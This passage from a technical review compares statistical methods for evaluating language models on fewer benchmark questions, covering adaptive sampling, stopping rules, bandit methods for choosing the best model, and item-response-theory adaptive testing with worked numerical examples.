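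The first tests of these methods used simulated banks of 500 questions, with the true probability of a right answer to each question as the forecast. In one bank, the model was almost certain to answer nearly every question correctly. In the other, 75% of the questions were very easy, 20% had a 70–80% chance of a right answer and 5% had a 15–35% chance. The methods were compared by how many questions they needed to narrow the interval to a total width of between 5 and 15 points. RIPr needed fewer questions than betting in most cases. With betting, the growth-oriented rule did much worse than uniform sampling, even though the forecasts were perfect.

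The second test used forecasts from Wu and colleagues' factor model, based on earlier models' results on 500 MMLU-Pro questions. Those models averaged 26%. The new models were simulated in five ways:

| Simulated model | Average chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| Similar to earlier models | 25% |
| Weaker, but finds similar questions hard | 16% |
| Much stronger, but finds similar questions hard | 94% |
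| Finds different questions hard | 42% |
| 90% chance on most questions, 70% on some and 10% on a few | 83% |

Hsu and Shekhar tried uniform sampling, the growth-oriented rule, and the two mixed rules described earlier, which are partly growth-oriented. No rule was best on all five models. Betting was the only construction with which uniform sampling always stayed competitive. The intervals narrowed more slowly for the last three models in the table.

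The test had only 16 runs for each combination of model and method. In most cases coverage reached 95%, and the few shortfalls could be due to chance, since a single miss in 16 runs lowers coverage to 94%. The program also checked only 400 candidate accuracies, a shortcut that Hsu and Shekhar warn does not, in general, give a valid confidence sequence.

### Why uniform sampling is hard to beat

One of the two reasons Hsu and Shekhar give for slow progress is prediction error, which mainly affects RIPr because that method uses the forecasts as its best description of the model. Suppose the evaluator swaps the forecasts for the two groups in the example bank and tests the false candidate of 70% with uniform sampling. The wealth then typically shrinks by about 1% per question, instead of growing by about 1.8% as it would with correct forecasts, so the evaluator won't discard 70% unless the forecasts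 improve. Betting on φ avoids this problem because bad forecasts make φ noisier without changing its average. When Hsu and Shekhar added random errors to perfect forecasts, the RIPr intervals widened more than the betting intervals.

The other reason is very small selection probabilities, which mainly affect betting. If a question has a twentieth of its probability under uniform sampling, a surprising answer to it can change φ by almost 20. The evaluator has to keep every bet small enough to survive that answer, even if the question never comes up. For a candidate of 73%, this limits λ to about 0.05, whereas the best bet in the example bank with the square-root rule is about 0.29. Adding one such question would raise the typical number of questions needed to discard 73% from about 470 to 1,700.

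Uniform sampling with the same good forecasts would need about 500 questions. In this example, the square-root rule saves about 30 questions when all goes well, but one very small selection probability can add more than a thousand.

Uniform selection also does well in sequential active inference, Zrnic and Candès's method for items that arrive in a stream. The method sets the probability of requesting an answer by combining a constant rate with one that depends on how uncertain the forecast is, and the original experiments weighted the two equally. Using the same code and survey data, Sfyraki and Wang found in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) that a constant rate alone gave slightly narrower intervals. On two other real datasets and a synthetic one, the constant rate was comparable and often slightly better.

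Unreliable uncertainty estimates are the obvious explanation for why targeting added little, but Sfyraki and Wang suspect they are not the only one, because a learning rule designed to reduce the error settled on asking at the highest constant rate the budget allowed. But that rule had to set the rate before seeing each item, so it could not favour the uncertain ones. Under that restriction, asking as often as possible necessarily gives the smallest error. The evidence that targeting adds little therefore comes more from the experiments than from the theory.

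### Stopping when a Bayesian estimate is precise

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a program from the UK AI Security Institute for tests that ask each question several times. The program starts with a prior distribution for the model's performance and updates it as answers arrive. It stops repeating a question once that question's result is clear, and ends the whole test once the 97% credible interval for average performance is narrower than a chosen width, by default 5 points. This interval has a 97% probability of containing the true average if the prior and the statistical model are right. The program can also end the test if the interval stops shrinking before it reaches the chosen width.

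Pilditch tested it on nine combinations of model, task and scoring method, each with about 200 questions and 10 attempts per question. All nine runs stopped early, skipping 57% to 97% of the attempts. The mean score differed from the full run's by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

With right-or-wrong marking, the savings were 59–84% and came entirely from repeating questions fewer times, so they don't apply to benchmarks that use each question once. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored about 5% on hard mathematics problems, needed 318 attempts out of 2,000, made up of one attempt at each of the 200 problems and 118 repeats. In four of the other six tests, which used graded scores, the program stopped before it had asked every question. The earliest stop came after 54 attempts.

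A fixed sample of the same size would have been similarly accurate. For the tests with right-or-wrong marking, Pilditch took samples of the same size as optstop's, in 100 random orders, and their means differed from the full-run score by at most 1.7 points. Like other stopping rules, optstop is useful because the evaluator doesn't have to know the right sample size in advance.

Bayesian updating gives the same result whatever made the evaluator stop, provided the prior was fixed beforehand, but it does not guarantee that intervals will contain the true value as often as intended. In simulations with answers scored right or wrong, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

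The main cause seems to be that the interval describes the average over the questions asked, while the simulation checked it against the average over all possible questions. Half of the error in those simulations came from which questions were sampled. Leaving out that half would reduce coverage from 94% to about 82% and give an average interval width of 7.1 points in the middle of the accuracy range, close to the 7.0 that Pilditch reported. An evaluator can ignore this source of error only after asking every question in the bank at least once.

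The method also requires questions in random order, but the institute's testing software does not shuffle them by default. Pilditch warns that adaptive question selection may invalidate the stopping decision, so evaluators can't simply add this rule to a procedure that favours uncertain questions.

Stopping early is riskier when successes are rare, so optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target if the estimated success rate is below 1%. In a simulated test where 0.65% of attempts succeeded, optstop without this adjustment stopped after 120 attempts and estimated a success rate of 2.7%. With the adjustment, it continued to 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%.

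### What each method guarantees

| Method | When the evaluator can stop | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 95% interval | At a sample size fixed in advance | Contains the true accuracy in about 95% of runs | Enough answers for the normal approximation |
| Pocock's correction | At any planned check | All the intervals contain the true accuracy in about 95% of runs | Number of checks fixed in advance; independent answers; normal approximation |
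| Confidence sequence | At any time, for any reason | All the intervals contain the true accuracy in at least 95% of runs | Known, nonzero selection probabilities; bets and forecasts set before each answer |
| Bayesian precision rule | When the interval is narrow enough or stops shrinking | The stated probability holds if the prior and model are right; no guaranteed coverage | Random question order; comparable questions within each group |

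Factorized Active Querying belongs in the first row, because its interval is valid only at a budget chosen in advance.

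## Dividing a budget among several models

An evaluator testing several models chooses at every step which model to ask next and which question to ask it. The right choices depend on whether the evaluator wants an accurate score for every model or only to find the best one.

### Equal shares and shares by uncertainty

The simplest plan is to ask every model the same number of questions. Suppose three models have accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50%, and the evaluator can ask 300 random questions in all. With 100 questions per model, the variances of the three accuracy estimates are 0.0009, 0.0021 and 0.0025, for a total of 0.0055.

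The reasoning behind the square-root rule for questions also applies to models. To minimise the total variance, the evaluator gives each model a share of the budget proportional to √[θ(1 − θ)], the standard deviation of one answer. To make all three scores equally precise, the evaluator makes the shares proportional to θ(1 − θ) instead.

| Goal | Questions for the 90%, 70% and 50% models | 95% half-widths | Total variance |
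|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 100, 100, 100 | ±5.9, ±9.0, ±9.8 | 0.0055 |
| Smallest total variance | 72, 109, 119 | ±6.9, ±8.6, ±9.0 | 0.0053 |
| Equal precision | 49, 115, 136 | ±8.4, ±8.4, ±8.4 | 0.0055 |

The second plan cuts the total variance by only 4%, because the standard deviation changes slowly between accuracies of 50% and 90%. The gain is larger when one model is almost perfect. For two models with accuracies of 99% and 50%, the best split has 31% less total variance than equal shares.

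The evaluator doesn't know the variances at the start and has to estimate them from the first answers. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) does this for a related problem, in which a language model grades a set of answers and its grades for the same answer vary between attempts. The method requests more grades for the answers whose grades vary most. On two datasets, its largest error was smaller than when the same budget was split equally among the answers.

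An evaluator looking for the best model should instead give most of the questions to models that are close to the top and hard to tell apart. Twenty questions per model would usually be enough to rule out the 50% model, since it trails the leader by 40 points and the interval for that gap is about ±26 points. Yet the plan with the smallest total variance gives this model the most questions.

### Asking models the same questions

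Suppose models A and B have accuracies of 77% and 75% on the example bank of 10,000 questions. As before, A alone gets 600 questions right and B alone gets 400. If both answer the same n random questions, the variance of the estimated gap is

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

where the variances and the covariance are those of single answers. Both models are right on 71% of the bank, so the covariance is 0.71 − 0.77 × 0.75 = 0.1325, and the top of the fraction is 0.1771 + 0.1875 − 0.2650 = 0.0996. With separate random samples the covariance term disappears and the top is 0.3646. Ignoring the finite-population correction, narrowing the interval for the gap to ±2 points takes about 960 shared questions, or 3,500 separate questions for each model. Sharing would do harm only if the covariance were negative, meaning that B tended to succeed where A failed.

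These two models are unusually alike. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models is about the same as the variance of one model's score. In those cases, asking both models the same questions roughly halves the variance of the difference, compared with asking them separate questions. Miller puts the reduction at a third in an example with a correlation of 0.5, but his formula gives a half.

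Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable when tested on separate samples of problems, and by 8 points when tested on the same problems. Averaging many answers to each shared problem lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points. Repeated answers help because similar problems are hard for both models, so most of the remaining noise in the difference comes from randomness in individual answers.

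Adaptive sampling can lose the benefit of sharing questions between models. Suppose B has a 93% chance on each easier question and a 48% chance on each harder one. The evaluator forecasts both models correctly and runs the square-root rule separately for each, with 400 questions per model. Each accuracy estimate is more precise than one from a random sample, at ±3.2 points for A and ±3.5 for B. But the interval for the gap is ±4.7 points, compared with ±3.1 for 400 shared random questions chosen without forecasts. The forecasts account for the difference between the two groups of questions, while sharing also cancels the variation in difficulty among the harder questions that is common to both models.

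An evaluator can keep both benefits by running one adaptive sequence and asking both models every question in it. The selection probabilities are then the same for both models, so the corrected estimates remain valid and the sampling error the models share still cancels in the comparison.

### Upper confidence bounds

With many candidates, asking every model every selected question wastes money on the weak ones. Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, treat the choice of model as a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines in which a gambler keeps deciding which machine to play next. Their first method, UCB-E, adapts an existing bandit algorithm. For each model i it computes an upper confidence bound:

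B(i) = average score so far + √(a / n(i))

where n(i) is the number of questions that model i has answered and a controls how much the method explores. Zhou and colleagues set a to 1. The method picks the model with the highest bound, asks it a random question that it has not yet answered, updates the bound and repeats. When the budget runs out, it names the model with the highest average.

A model can have a high bound because it scores well or because it has answered few questions. Asking it more questions shrinks the bonus, so the bounds of all the models stay roughly level. Suppose two more models, at 70% and 50%, join A and B. If every average equals the true accuracy, the questions divide like this by the time A has answered 400:

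| Accuracy | Questions | Average plus bonus | 95% half-width for the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 400 | 77 + 5 = 82 | ±4.1 |
| 75% | 204 | 75 + 7 = 82 | ±5.9 |
| 70% | 69 | 70 + 12 = 82 | ±10.8 |
| 50% | 10 | 50 + 32 = 82 | ±31 |

UCB-E gives the two leaders 88% of the questions, but it draws each model's questions separately, so the interval for the gap between A and B is ±7.2 points. If the evaluator had put the same 171 questions to all four models, with the same total budget, the interval would be ±4.7 points. With only four candidates, sharing questions narrows the interval more than avoiding the weak models does.

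The balance changes when there are many candidates and few questions. Zhou and colleagues tested six datasets, each with 103 to 205 candidates and 784 to 1,546 questions. Some candidates were different models, and others were the same model with different prompts or settings. On a version of AlpacaEval with 153 models and 805 questions, their methods reliably found a top model with 8% of the full evaluation, while three non-adaptive methods, one of which asked every model the same questions, needed 80 to 90%. With 8% of the full evaluation, one could ask all 153 models 64 questions each, or ask a dozen models all 805. Models that have answered nearly all the questions have also answered nearly the same ones.

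Zhou and colleagues measure the difficulty of a search by H, the sum of 1/gap² over all the models except the best. In the four-model example, the gaps are 2, 7 and 27 points, so H is 2,500 + 204 + 14 = 2,718, nearly all of it from B. Across their datasets H ranged from 966 to 107,445, and higher values did go with larger budgets. They also prove that, with a suitable value of a, UCB-E finds the best of m models with probability at least

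1 − 2Tm × exp[−(T − m) / (18H)]

where T is the total number of calls to the models. This guarantee is far too loose to plan a budget. On all six datasets the formula gives a negative number even when T is large enough to ask every model every question.

### Adding low-rank predictions

Their second method, UCB-E-LRF, predicts the missing scores. It works as follows:

1. Ask a random 5% of all the model-question pairs.
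2. Give each model one number and each question one number, so that their product fits the known scores as closely as possible.
3. Repeat the fit 64 times, leaving out some known scores at random each time. The average of the 64 predictions fills each blank, and their spread measures the uncertainty.
4. Compute each model's average over known and predicted scores, and add a bonus proportional to its average uncertainty.
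5. Take the model with the highest total and ask it the question with the most uncertain prediction. Then return to step 2.

The spread in step 3 comes from having too little data, so it is closer to uncertainty about the model than to randomness in its answers. On the hardest dataset, 205 school mathematics prompts for one model, a version that used the predictions but drew its questions at random did much worse than the version that chose them by this spread.

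UCB-E-LRF saved about 10% of the full evaluation budget compared with UCB-E on the hard datasets, where many candidates were nearly tied. On the easy datasets, UCB-E was better by 2 to 3%. Both methods used batches of 32 questions. Batches of 128 clearly hurt the results, because the evaluator then commits too much of the budget before seeing any answers.

### Keeping the intervals valid

UCB-E-LRF treats its predictions as if they were scores, so a consistent error in them biases a model's average. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026) correct for this with PULSE, a method introduced in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*. Each time PULSE picks a model, it draws a question uniformly from those the model has not yet answered and computes φ, the single-step value in the prediction-corrected estimate, using the version for sampling without replacement.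 The forecasts in φ come from a factor model like Wu and colleagues', and PULSE multiplies them by a weight λ between 0 and 1. It chooses λ from earlier answers only, and lowers it when the forecasts have been poor. It then averages φ over all the times it has picked that model.

Tolochinsky and colleagues prove an interval that holds for any sample size, without the normal approximation. For 400 random questions from the example bank with good forecasts, it is wider, at about ±5.5 points compared with ±3.5 from the normal approximation, and the evaluator must already know an upper limit on the variance. PULSE chooses the next model using the same bonus as UCB-E rather than this interval. That bonus depends only on the number of answers, so better forecasts improve the averages but don't change the bonus.

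The test used Wu and colleagues' data, with the roughly 2,200 newer models as the candidates. The budget was 540,800 calls, about 2% of all model-question pairs on MMLU-Pro. Tolochinsky and colleagues also built searches of varying difficulty among 1,000 strong models, with the runner-up about 1, 2 or 3 points behind the best model. Over 500 repetitions, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer calls than UCB-E to find the best model 95% of the time.

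A third version, which filled the blanks with uncorrected forecasts, did worst throughout, even though it had the same information as PULSE. One likely reason is that a bandit stops testing a model that looks weak, so it never collects the answers that would show the forecasts were too low. The experiment doesn't show whether PULSE would beat UCB-E-LRF, Zhou and colleagues' second method, because the third version, unlike UCB-E-LRF, had no uncertainty bonus from repeated fits and picked questions at random.

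### Choosing only the next model

Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, simplify the problem by fixing the order of the questions. Every model works through the same list, and the evaluator decides only which model answers its next question. If A has answered 400 questions and B 204, then A has answered all of B's questions. Zouhar and colleagues prove that this nesting makes the estimated gap between two models as precise as possible for given numbers of answers, if questions differ only in difficulty and each question is equally difficult for every model.

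In the four-model example, asking every model the questions in the same random order would narrow the interval for the gap between A and B from ±7.2 points to ±5.2. Comparing the two models only on their 204 shared questions would narrow it further, to ±4.3, because B didn't answer A's other 196 questions, so differences in their difficulty don't cancel.

Zouhar and colleagues prove that, even with these simplifications, finding the ideal allocation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. This holds even if the evaluator already knows every score. The proof turns the knapsack problem, in which a packer chooses the most valuable items that fit a weight limit, into an allocation problem. It uses groups of models in which one model moves above its rivals only after a particular number of extra answers. The budget corresponds to the weight limit, and the number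 of correctly ordered pairs corresponds to the value.

They therefore use simpler rules. Rank sampling first tests every model on five items, then picks each model with a probability proportional to 1/rank. With 15 models, the current leader gets 30% of the remaining budget, the second 15% and the last-placed model 2%. This rule is optimal for the simplified goal of minimising the sum of the models' variances, weighted by 1/rank². The proof assumes that all models have the same variance and that their estimates are independent, although the models share items in order to make the estimates dependent. Another rule, confusion minimisation, also considers the gaps between models. It picks the model for which one more answer would most increase the evaluator's confidence in the ranking, again with more weight on the top ranks.

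The test replayed 37 human evaluations of machine translation from the WMT competitions of 2023 to 2025, with an average of 15 models and 570 items. The outcome was a rank correlation that gives more weight to the top places, averaged over all budgets, where 1 means a perfect ranking:

| Method | Random order, plain averages | Hard and cheap items first, plain averages | Hard and cheap items first, adjusted for difficulty |
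|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.924 | 0.942 | 0.942 |
| Rank sampling | 0.951 | 0.949 | 0.962 |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.943 | 0.960 | 0.960 |

In random order, confusion minimisation reached 0.950. A step-by-step search that could see all the true scores reached 0.951, no better than rank sampling.

Adjusting for difficulty matters when the questions are not in random order. If the example bank began with its 4,000 harder questions, model A would score 50% on the first 4,000 and 72.5% on the first 8,000, so a copy of A with half as many answers would look much worse than the original. Zouhar and colleagues correct for this by fitting a quality for each model and a difficulty for each item, then predicting the missing scores. With easy items first, this correction raised rank sampling from 0.849 to 0.903. WMT has since used dynamic allocation in its 2026 human evaluation.

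### Why the averages are biased

Even with questions in random order, letting the scores decide who gets the next question biases the plain averages. Suppose two models both have an accuracy of 50%. The evaluator asks each of them one question and gives a third question to the one that is ahead, or tosses a coin if they are level. The table shows the average result for each pair of first answers:

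| First answers | Model 1's final average | Average of the apparent winner |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 87.5% | 100% |
| Only model 1 right | 75% | 75% |
| Only model 2 right | 0% | 75% |
| Both wrong | 12.5% | 25% |
| Mean of the four cases | 43.75% | 68.75% |

Model 1's score averages less than 50% because a lucky start earns it another question, which tends to pull its score back down, while an unlucky start often goes uncorrected. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that plain averages can't be biased upwards under a broad class of rules that favour the current leader. This applies to a model chosen in advance, but evaluators usually report the winner. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that the winner's average can be biased upwards. In the example, the winner appears to have an accuracy of 69%.

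PULSE does not remove this bias. Its φ is correct on average at every step, but the number of steps for each model depends on earlier results, and dividing by that number reintroduces the bias. The bias shrinks as answers accumulate, so it matters most for the models that the bandit stopped sampling early. Those models also have the widest intervals, such as the ±31 points for the 50% model above. A bandit run can therefore find a good winner without producing a usable table of scores. An evaluator who also wants to publish the winner's accuracy can test it on a fresh random sample of questions, or on all the remaining questions in the bank.

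### Estimating all the models together

Fisch and colleagues' CollabEval is for evaluators who want scores and gaps for every new model. It puts earlier and new models into one table and fills the blanks with a low-rank approximation, so each new model's answers also help predict the others'.

As in the single-model estimate, each answer must be forecast without using that answer. CollabEval therefore splits the questions that the new models have answered into several groups. It hides all the new models' answers to one group at a time, fits the table without them and predicts the hidden answers. Each model's estimate is its average forecast over the bank plus its average surprise, which is the actual score on an answer minus the forecast. The method also estimates the covariance between models and uses it to compute an interval for the accuracy gap between each pair.

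Fisch and colleagues tested this on five benchmarks covering knowledge, instructions, sourced answers, translation and software repair. When the evaluator had asked only a small part of the bank, the intervals for single models were over 20% narrower than those from a plain random sample. On average, the method needed 45% of the questions to match the precision that a plain sample reached with 60%. Sharing questions among the new models made almost no difference to these scores.

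For gaps between new models, CollabEval with shared questions gave intervals over 30% narrower than separate random samples did. Sharing probably accounts for much of that, since halving the variance narrows an interval by 29% even without forecasts. Asking each model different questions could still help when there are few earlier models, because it fills in more of the table. When the evaluator compares a new model with an earlier one that has answered the whole bank, every question the new model answers is shared anyway.

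CollabEval's intervals assume that the evaluator picks the questions at random, without looking at the answers. Adding adaptive selection would require weights like those in the prediction-corrected estimate.

### Questions on which the candidates disagree

Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, look for questions that separate the candidates. Their method, Select-LLM, starts by giving every model the same probability of being the best. It then picks the question with the lowest value of

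Σ P(j) × P(k) × s(j, k)

where the sum runs over all pairs of models, P is the current probability of being the best and s is the similarity of the two models' answers. An expert supplies the correct answer, and the method raises the probability of the models that came close to it.

Suppose three models have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% of being the best, and s is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. For a question where only the first model gives a different answer, the sum is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. For one where only the third model does, it is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Select-LLM picks the question with the lower sum, which separates the two models most likely to be best.

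Durmazkeser and colleagues tested the method on 23 datasets with 156 models in total. To find the best model in all 1,000 random trials, it needed 14.9% to 81.8% fewer expert answers than the best alternative on each dataset. But Select-LLM needs every model's answer to every question before it can choose which questions experts should answer. It therefore saves expert labour on new questions, but would save nothing on a benchmark with an answer key, where the cost is in running the models.

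To save those runs, the evaluator has to predict which questions the models will disagree on. Separate forecasts for each model are a poor guide to this. For a harder question in the example bank, forecasts of 50% for A and 48% for B would imply a 50% chance of disagreement if the two results were independent. Suppose the models disagree on 17.5% of the harder questions and 5% of the easier ones, which gives the 1,000 disagreements. The best selection probabilities for measuring the gap are then roughly proportional to the square roots of those rates. With 400 shared questions and the usual weights, using these probabilities narrows the interval only from ±3.1 to ±2.9 points.

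Better predictions would help more. Suppose the evaluator could use the records of similar earlier models to mark 2,000 questions that contained 900 of the disagreements. About 240 of the 400 questions would then come from that fifth of the bank, and the interval would shrink to ±2.2 points, which is still slightly more than A's two-point lead.

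## Computerised adaptive testing and how it differs from estimating accuracy

Educational researchers were choosing questions adaptively in the 1960s. In *Some Test Theory for Tailored Testing*, Lord (1968) defined a tailored test as one that uses an examinee's previous answers to pick each new question, to measure that person as well as possible. In *Robbins-Munro Procedures for Tailored Testing* (1969), he evaluated rules that match the next question's difficulty to the ability inferred so far.

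A conventional test gives everyone the same questions, often mostly of average difficulty. Weiss (2011), in *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing*, notes that this measures people near the average precisely and everyone else much less so. A very strong examinee gets nearly everything right, which shows only that the test was too easy for them. In simulations for *A Broad-Range Tailored Test of Verbal Ability* (1975), Lord found that a tailored test of 25 questions, meant for anyone from fifth grade to graduate school, measured verbal ability at least as well as a comparable conventional test of 50, and much better at most ability levels. Kingsbury and Weiss (1980) compared the reliability and validity of adaptive and conventional tests in *An Alternate-Forms Reliability and Concurrent Validity Comparison*. Weiss (1982), in *Improving measurement quality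 and efficiency with adaptive theory*, concluded, partly from tests of real people, that adaptive testing improved the quality or efficiency of measurement.

People who take a tailored test answer different questions, so their percentages aren't comparable. Someone who gets half of a hard set right may be more able than someone who gets three quarters of an easy set right. Item response theory (IRT) puts test-takers on one scale by accounting for which questions each person answered.

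### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, describes each question with two numbers. The chance that a test-taker with ability η answers correctly is

P = σ(a(η − b))

The difficulty b is the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination a measures how sharply the chance rises around that point. For a test-taker one unit above b, the chance is 73% if a = 1 and 88% if a = 2. The scale of the ability η is a convention, usually with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the population used to set it.

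The Rasch model assumes that every question has the same discrimination parameter, a. Birnbaum doubted this, citing five tests taken by 3,805 people. Even after excluding the most extreme tenth of the questions, the correlation between getting a question right and the total score ranged from about 0.31 to 0.67. Chance would explain only a small part of that spread.

In the two-parameter model, the weighted score Σ a(j)z(j) contains all the information about η in a set of answers. The score doesn't include the questions' difficulties, so two models that answer the same questions and get the same score also get the same ability estimate, even if one succeeded on harder questions than the other. Difficulty affects the estimate when test-takers answer different questions, because the same score on a harder set indicates higher ability.

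### One step of an adaptive test

Fisher information measures how much an answer is expected to reveal about ability. As η rises, P changes at a rate of aP(1 − P), and the answer itself has a variance of P(1 − P). The information is the square of the rate divided by the variance:

I = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

Suppose the current estimate of a model's ability is 0 and three questions remain:

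| Question | a | b | Chance of a right answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 27% | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 12% | 0.105 |

The computer asks question 2. Question 1 matches the model's level better, but question 2 has twice the discrimination, and discrimination is squared in the information formula. If the computer started from a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a right answer raises the estimate to about 0.80 and a wrong one lowers it to about −0.43. The computer then recalculates the information for the remaining questions. After a right answer, question 1 gives 0.21 and question 3, which is harder, gives nearly as much, at 0.18. After a wrong answer, the figures are 0.24 and 0.07.

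The cycle of estimating, picking, asking and updating continues until the standard error of η reaches a target. Information adds up across questions, and the standard error is approximately

SE(η) = 1 / √(sum of the information from the questions asked)

A target of 0.3 requires a total of 11.1, which takes about 14 questions as informative as question 2, or about 44 as informative as question 1.

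### Calibration, content balancing and exposure control

The evaluator has to know a and b for every question before the test begins. Estimating them is known as calibration, and it requires a response matrix. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used public results from 102 language models. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used more than 3,000 for their system, ATLAS. They also gave each question a third number, c, for the chance that even a very weak model gets it right:

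P = c + (1 − c) σ(a(η − b))

If test-takers who didn't know the answer picked at random from five options, the guessing parameter c would be 0.2. Guessing makes hard questions less informative, because a right answer may be luck. Fitting three numbers per question for thousands of questions at once is slow, so Li, Tang and colleagues split each benchmark into groups of at least 100 questions and calibrated each group separately. Every model had answered every question, so the researchers could then put the groups on a common scale.

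Pilditch points out that a new benchmark may have no calibrated questions. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did not need earlier models for calibration because they used a secret Chinese medical question bank calibrated on more than 40,000 students. They tested 38 language models, stopping each test when the standard error fell to about 0.3. The tests used an average of 37 of the 2,815 questions, and the ability estimates had a correlation of 0.988 with those from the full bank.

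Zheng and colleagues also report that the adaptive tests ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank. This is hard to reconcile with a standard error of 0.3, because six of the models had full-bank abilities between 0.93 and 0.99, and errors of that size should have changed the order of some of them. Their simulations show a more plausible benefit. To reach a standard error of 0.316, the adaptive test needed 58 questions on average and random selection needed 89. This modest gap makes sense because the bank's questions differ little in difficulty or discrimination. The bank also has too few hard questions for the best models. Its highest difficulty is 1.44, while OpenAI's o1 had an ability of 2.25. That model needed 73 questions and got 90% of them right, whereas models with abilities near zero needed about 23.

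The most informative questions may all concern the same topic. Content balancing gives each topic a set share of the test so that one topic doesn't dominate. For example, the computer can find the topic furthest below its share and ask the most informative question in it. Li, Tang and colleagues argue that shortened benchmarks need such constraints so that they don't overemphasise narrow skills.

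Exposure control limits how often the same question appears. In human exams, if most examinees see the same question, later examinees soon learn about it. ATLAS picks at random from the five most informative questions, which kept exposure rates below 12%. The overlap between tests was 11 to 23%. With language models, the worry is that developers could train on the questions that adaptive tests use most. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) suggest periodically refreshing the question bank and its calibration. Picking at random from the top five questions doesn't provide usable weights for estimating accuracy, because every other question has a selection probability of zero.

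### How the two goals change the selection

An accuracy estimate describes performance on a particular question bank, whereas ability is a position on a scale that should come out the same whichever calibrated questions the evaluator uses, if the response model is right.

The factor P(1 − P) appears in both methods, for different reasons. In accuracy sampling, it is the variance of an answer, and the square-root rule favours high-variance questions because they would otherwise add the most error. In an adaptive test, it is part of the information about η. A question whose answer the evaluator can predict with certainty gives no information about ability, so an adaptive test has no reason to ask it. The question still counts towards accuracy, though, so when estimating accuracy the evaluator has to give it some chance of selection in case the prediction is wrong.

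Discrimination matters only in the second case. The square-root rule does not distinguish between questions A and B from the earlier comparison of a coin toss with a gap in knowledge. But A has discrimination a = 4 and B has a = 0.1, so their Fisher information differs by a factor of 1,600.

Adaptive tests also manage without inverse-probability weights. The probability of a complete record of questions and answers is the product, over all the steps, of

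(chance of picking this question, given the earlier answers) × (chance of this answer, given η)

The first factor depends on what has already happened and not on η, so it doesn't affect which value of η fits the record best. The computer can therefore always pick the most informative question, without randomness. This requires a model's chance of answering a question correctly to depend only on η and the question's parameters. Adaptive testing thus relies on the response model where accuracy sampling relies on the selection probabilities.

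In the example bank, with a = 1 everywhere and the model at η = 0, the harder questions (a 50% chance of a correct answer) have b = 0 and the easier ones (95%) have b = −2.94. A harder question gives information of 0.25 and an easier one 0.05, so an adaptive test with a budget of 400 uses only harder questions and estimates η with a standard error of 0.1. The predicted accuracy is 77% with a margin of about ±2.5 points, compared with ±3.2 for the prediction-corrected estimate with the square-root rule, but this smaller margin depends on the response model being right.

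Suppose the model is unusual and has only an 85% chance of answering each easier question correctly, perhaps because it often fails to follow formatting instructions. Its true accuracy is then 71%. The adaptive test uses the same 400 harder questions and the model gets half of them right, so the estimate is again 77% ± 2.5. The prediction-corrected estimate would be centred on 71% because it includes some easier questions.

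Birnbaum was clear that the response model is an empirical claim. A researcher can define the ability scale so that any one question fits its curve perfectly, but only data can show whether the other questions then fit theirs.

ATLAS provides some evidence on how far the stated precision can be trusted. Li, Tang and colleagues compared the ability estimates from its short tests with those from the whole bank. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, the target in their strictest setting, the average absolute error would be 0.08. It was 0.06 on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, but 0.16 on both WinoGrande and HellaSwag, which test commonsense reasoning. Part of the excess may come from using a different formula for the whole-bank estimates. Picking the questions with the highest estimated discrimination can also contribute, because it favours those whose discrimination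 the calibration overestimated, which makes the test appear more precise than it is. The error on HellaSwag was this large even though Li, Tang and colleagues had checked the fit of their response model and rated it "good" on that benchmark.

### From ability back to accuracy

An evaluator who has estimated η can convert it to accuracy by adding the known answers to the predicted ones:

θ̂ = [ sum of z(j) over the questions asked + sum of P(j) over the rest ] / N

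ATLAS uses this formula, which comes from tinyBenchmarks. The formula resembles an active surrogate estimator, with the response model as the surrogate, and does not correct for bad predictions.

The conversion has three sources of error. The first is the error in η. In the example bank, predicted accuracy changes by 12.9 points per unit of η, so a test that stops at a standard error of 0.3 estimates accuracy only to within 7.6 points. The second is chance variation in the answers to unasked questions, which is small on a large bank. The third is error in the response curves, which asking more questions doesn't necessarily reduce.

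For ATLAS, the average errors were:

| Benchmark | Method | Questions asked | Error in ability | Error in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Random | 100 | 0.167 | 4.9 |
| WinoGrande | ATLAS, target 0.1 | 70 | 0.155 | 4.8 |
| WinoGrande | ATLAS, target 0.3 | 32 | 0.179 | 5.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Random | 100 | 0.103 | 2.1 |
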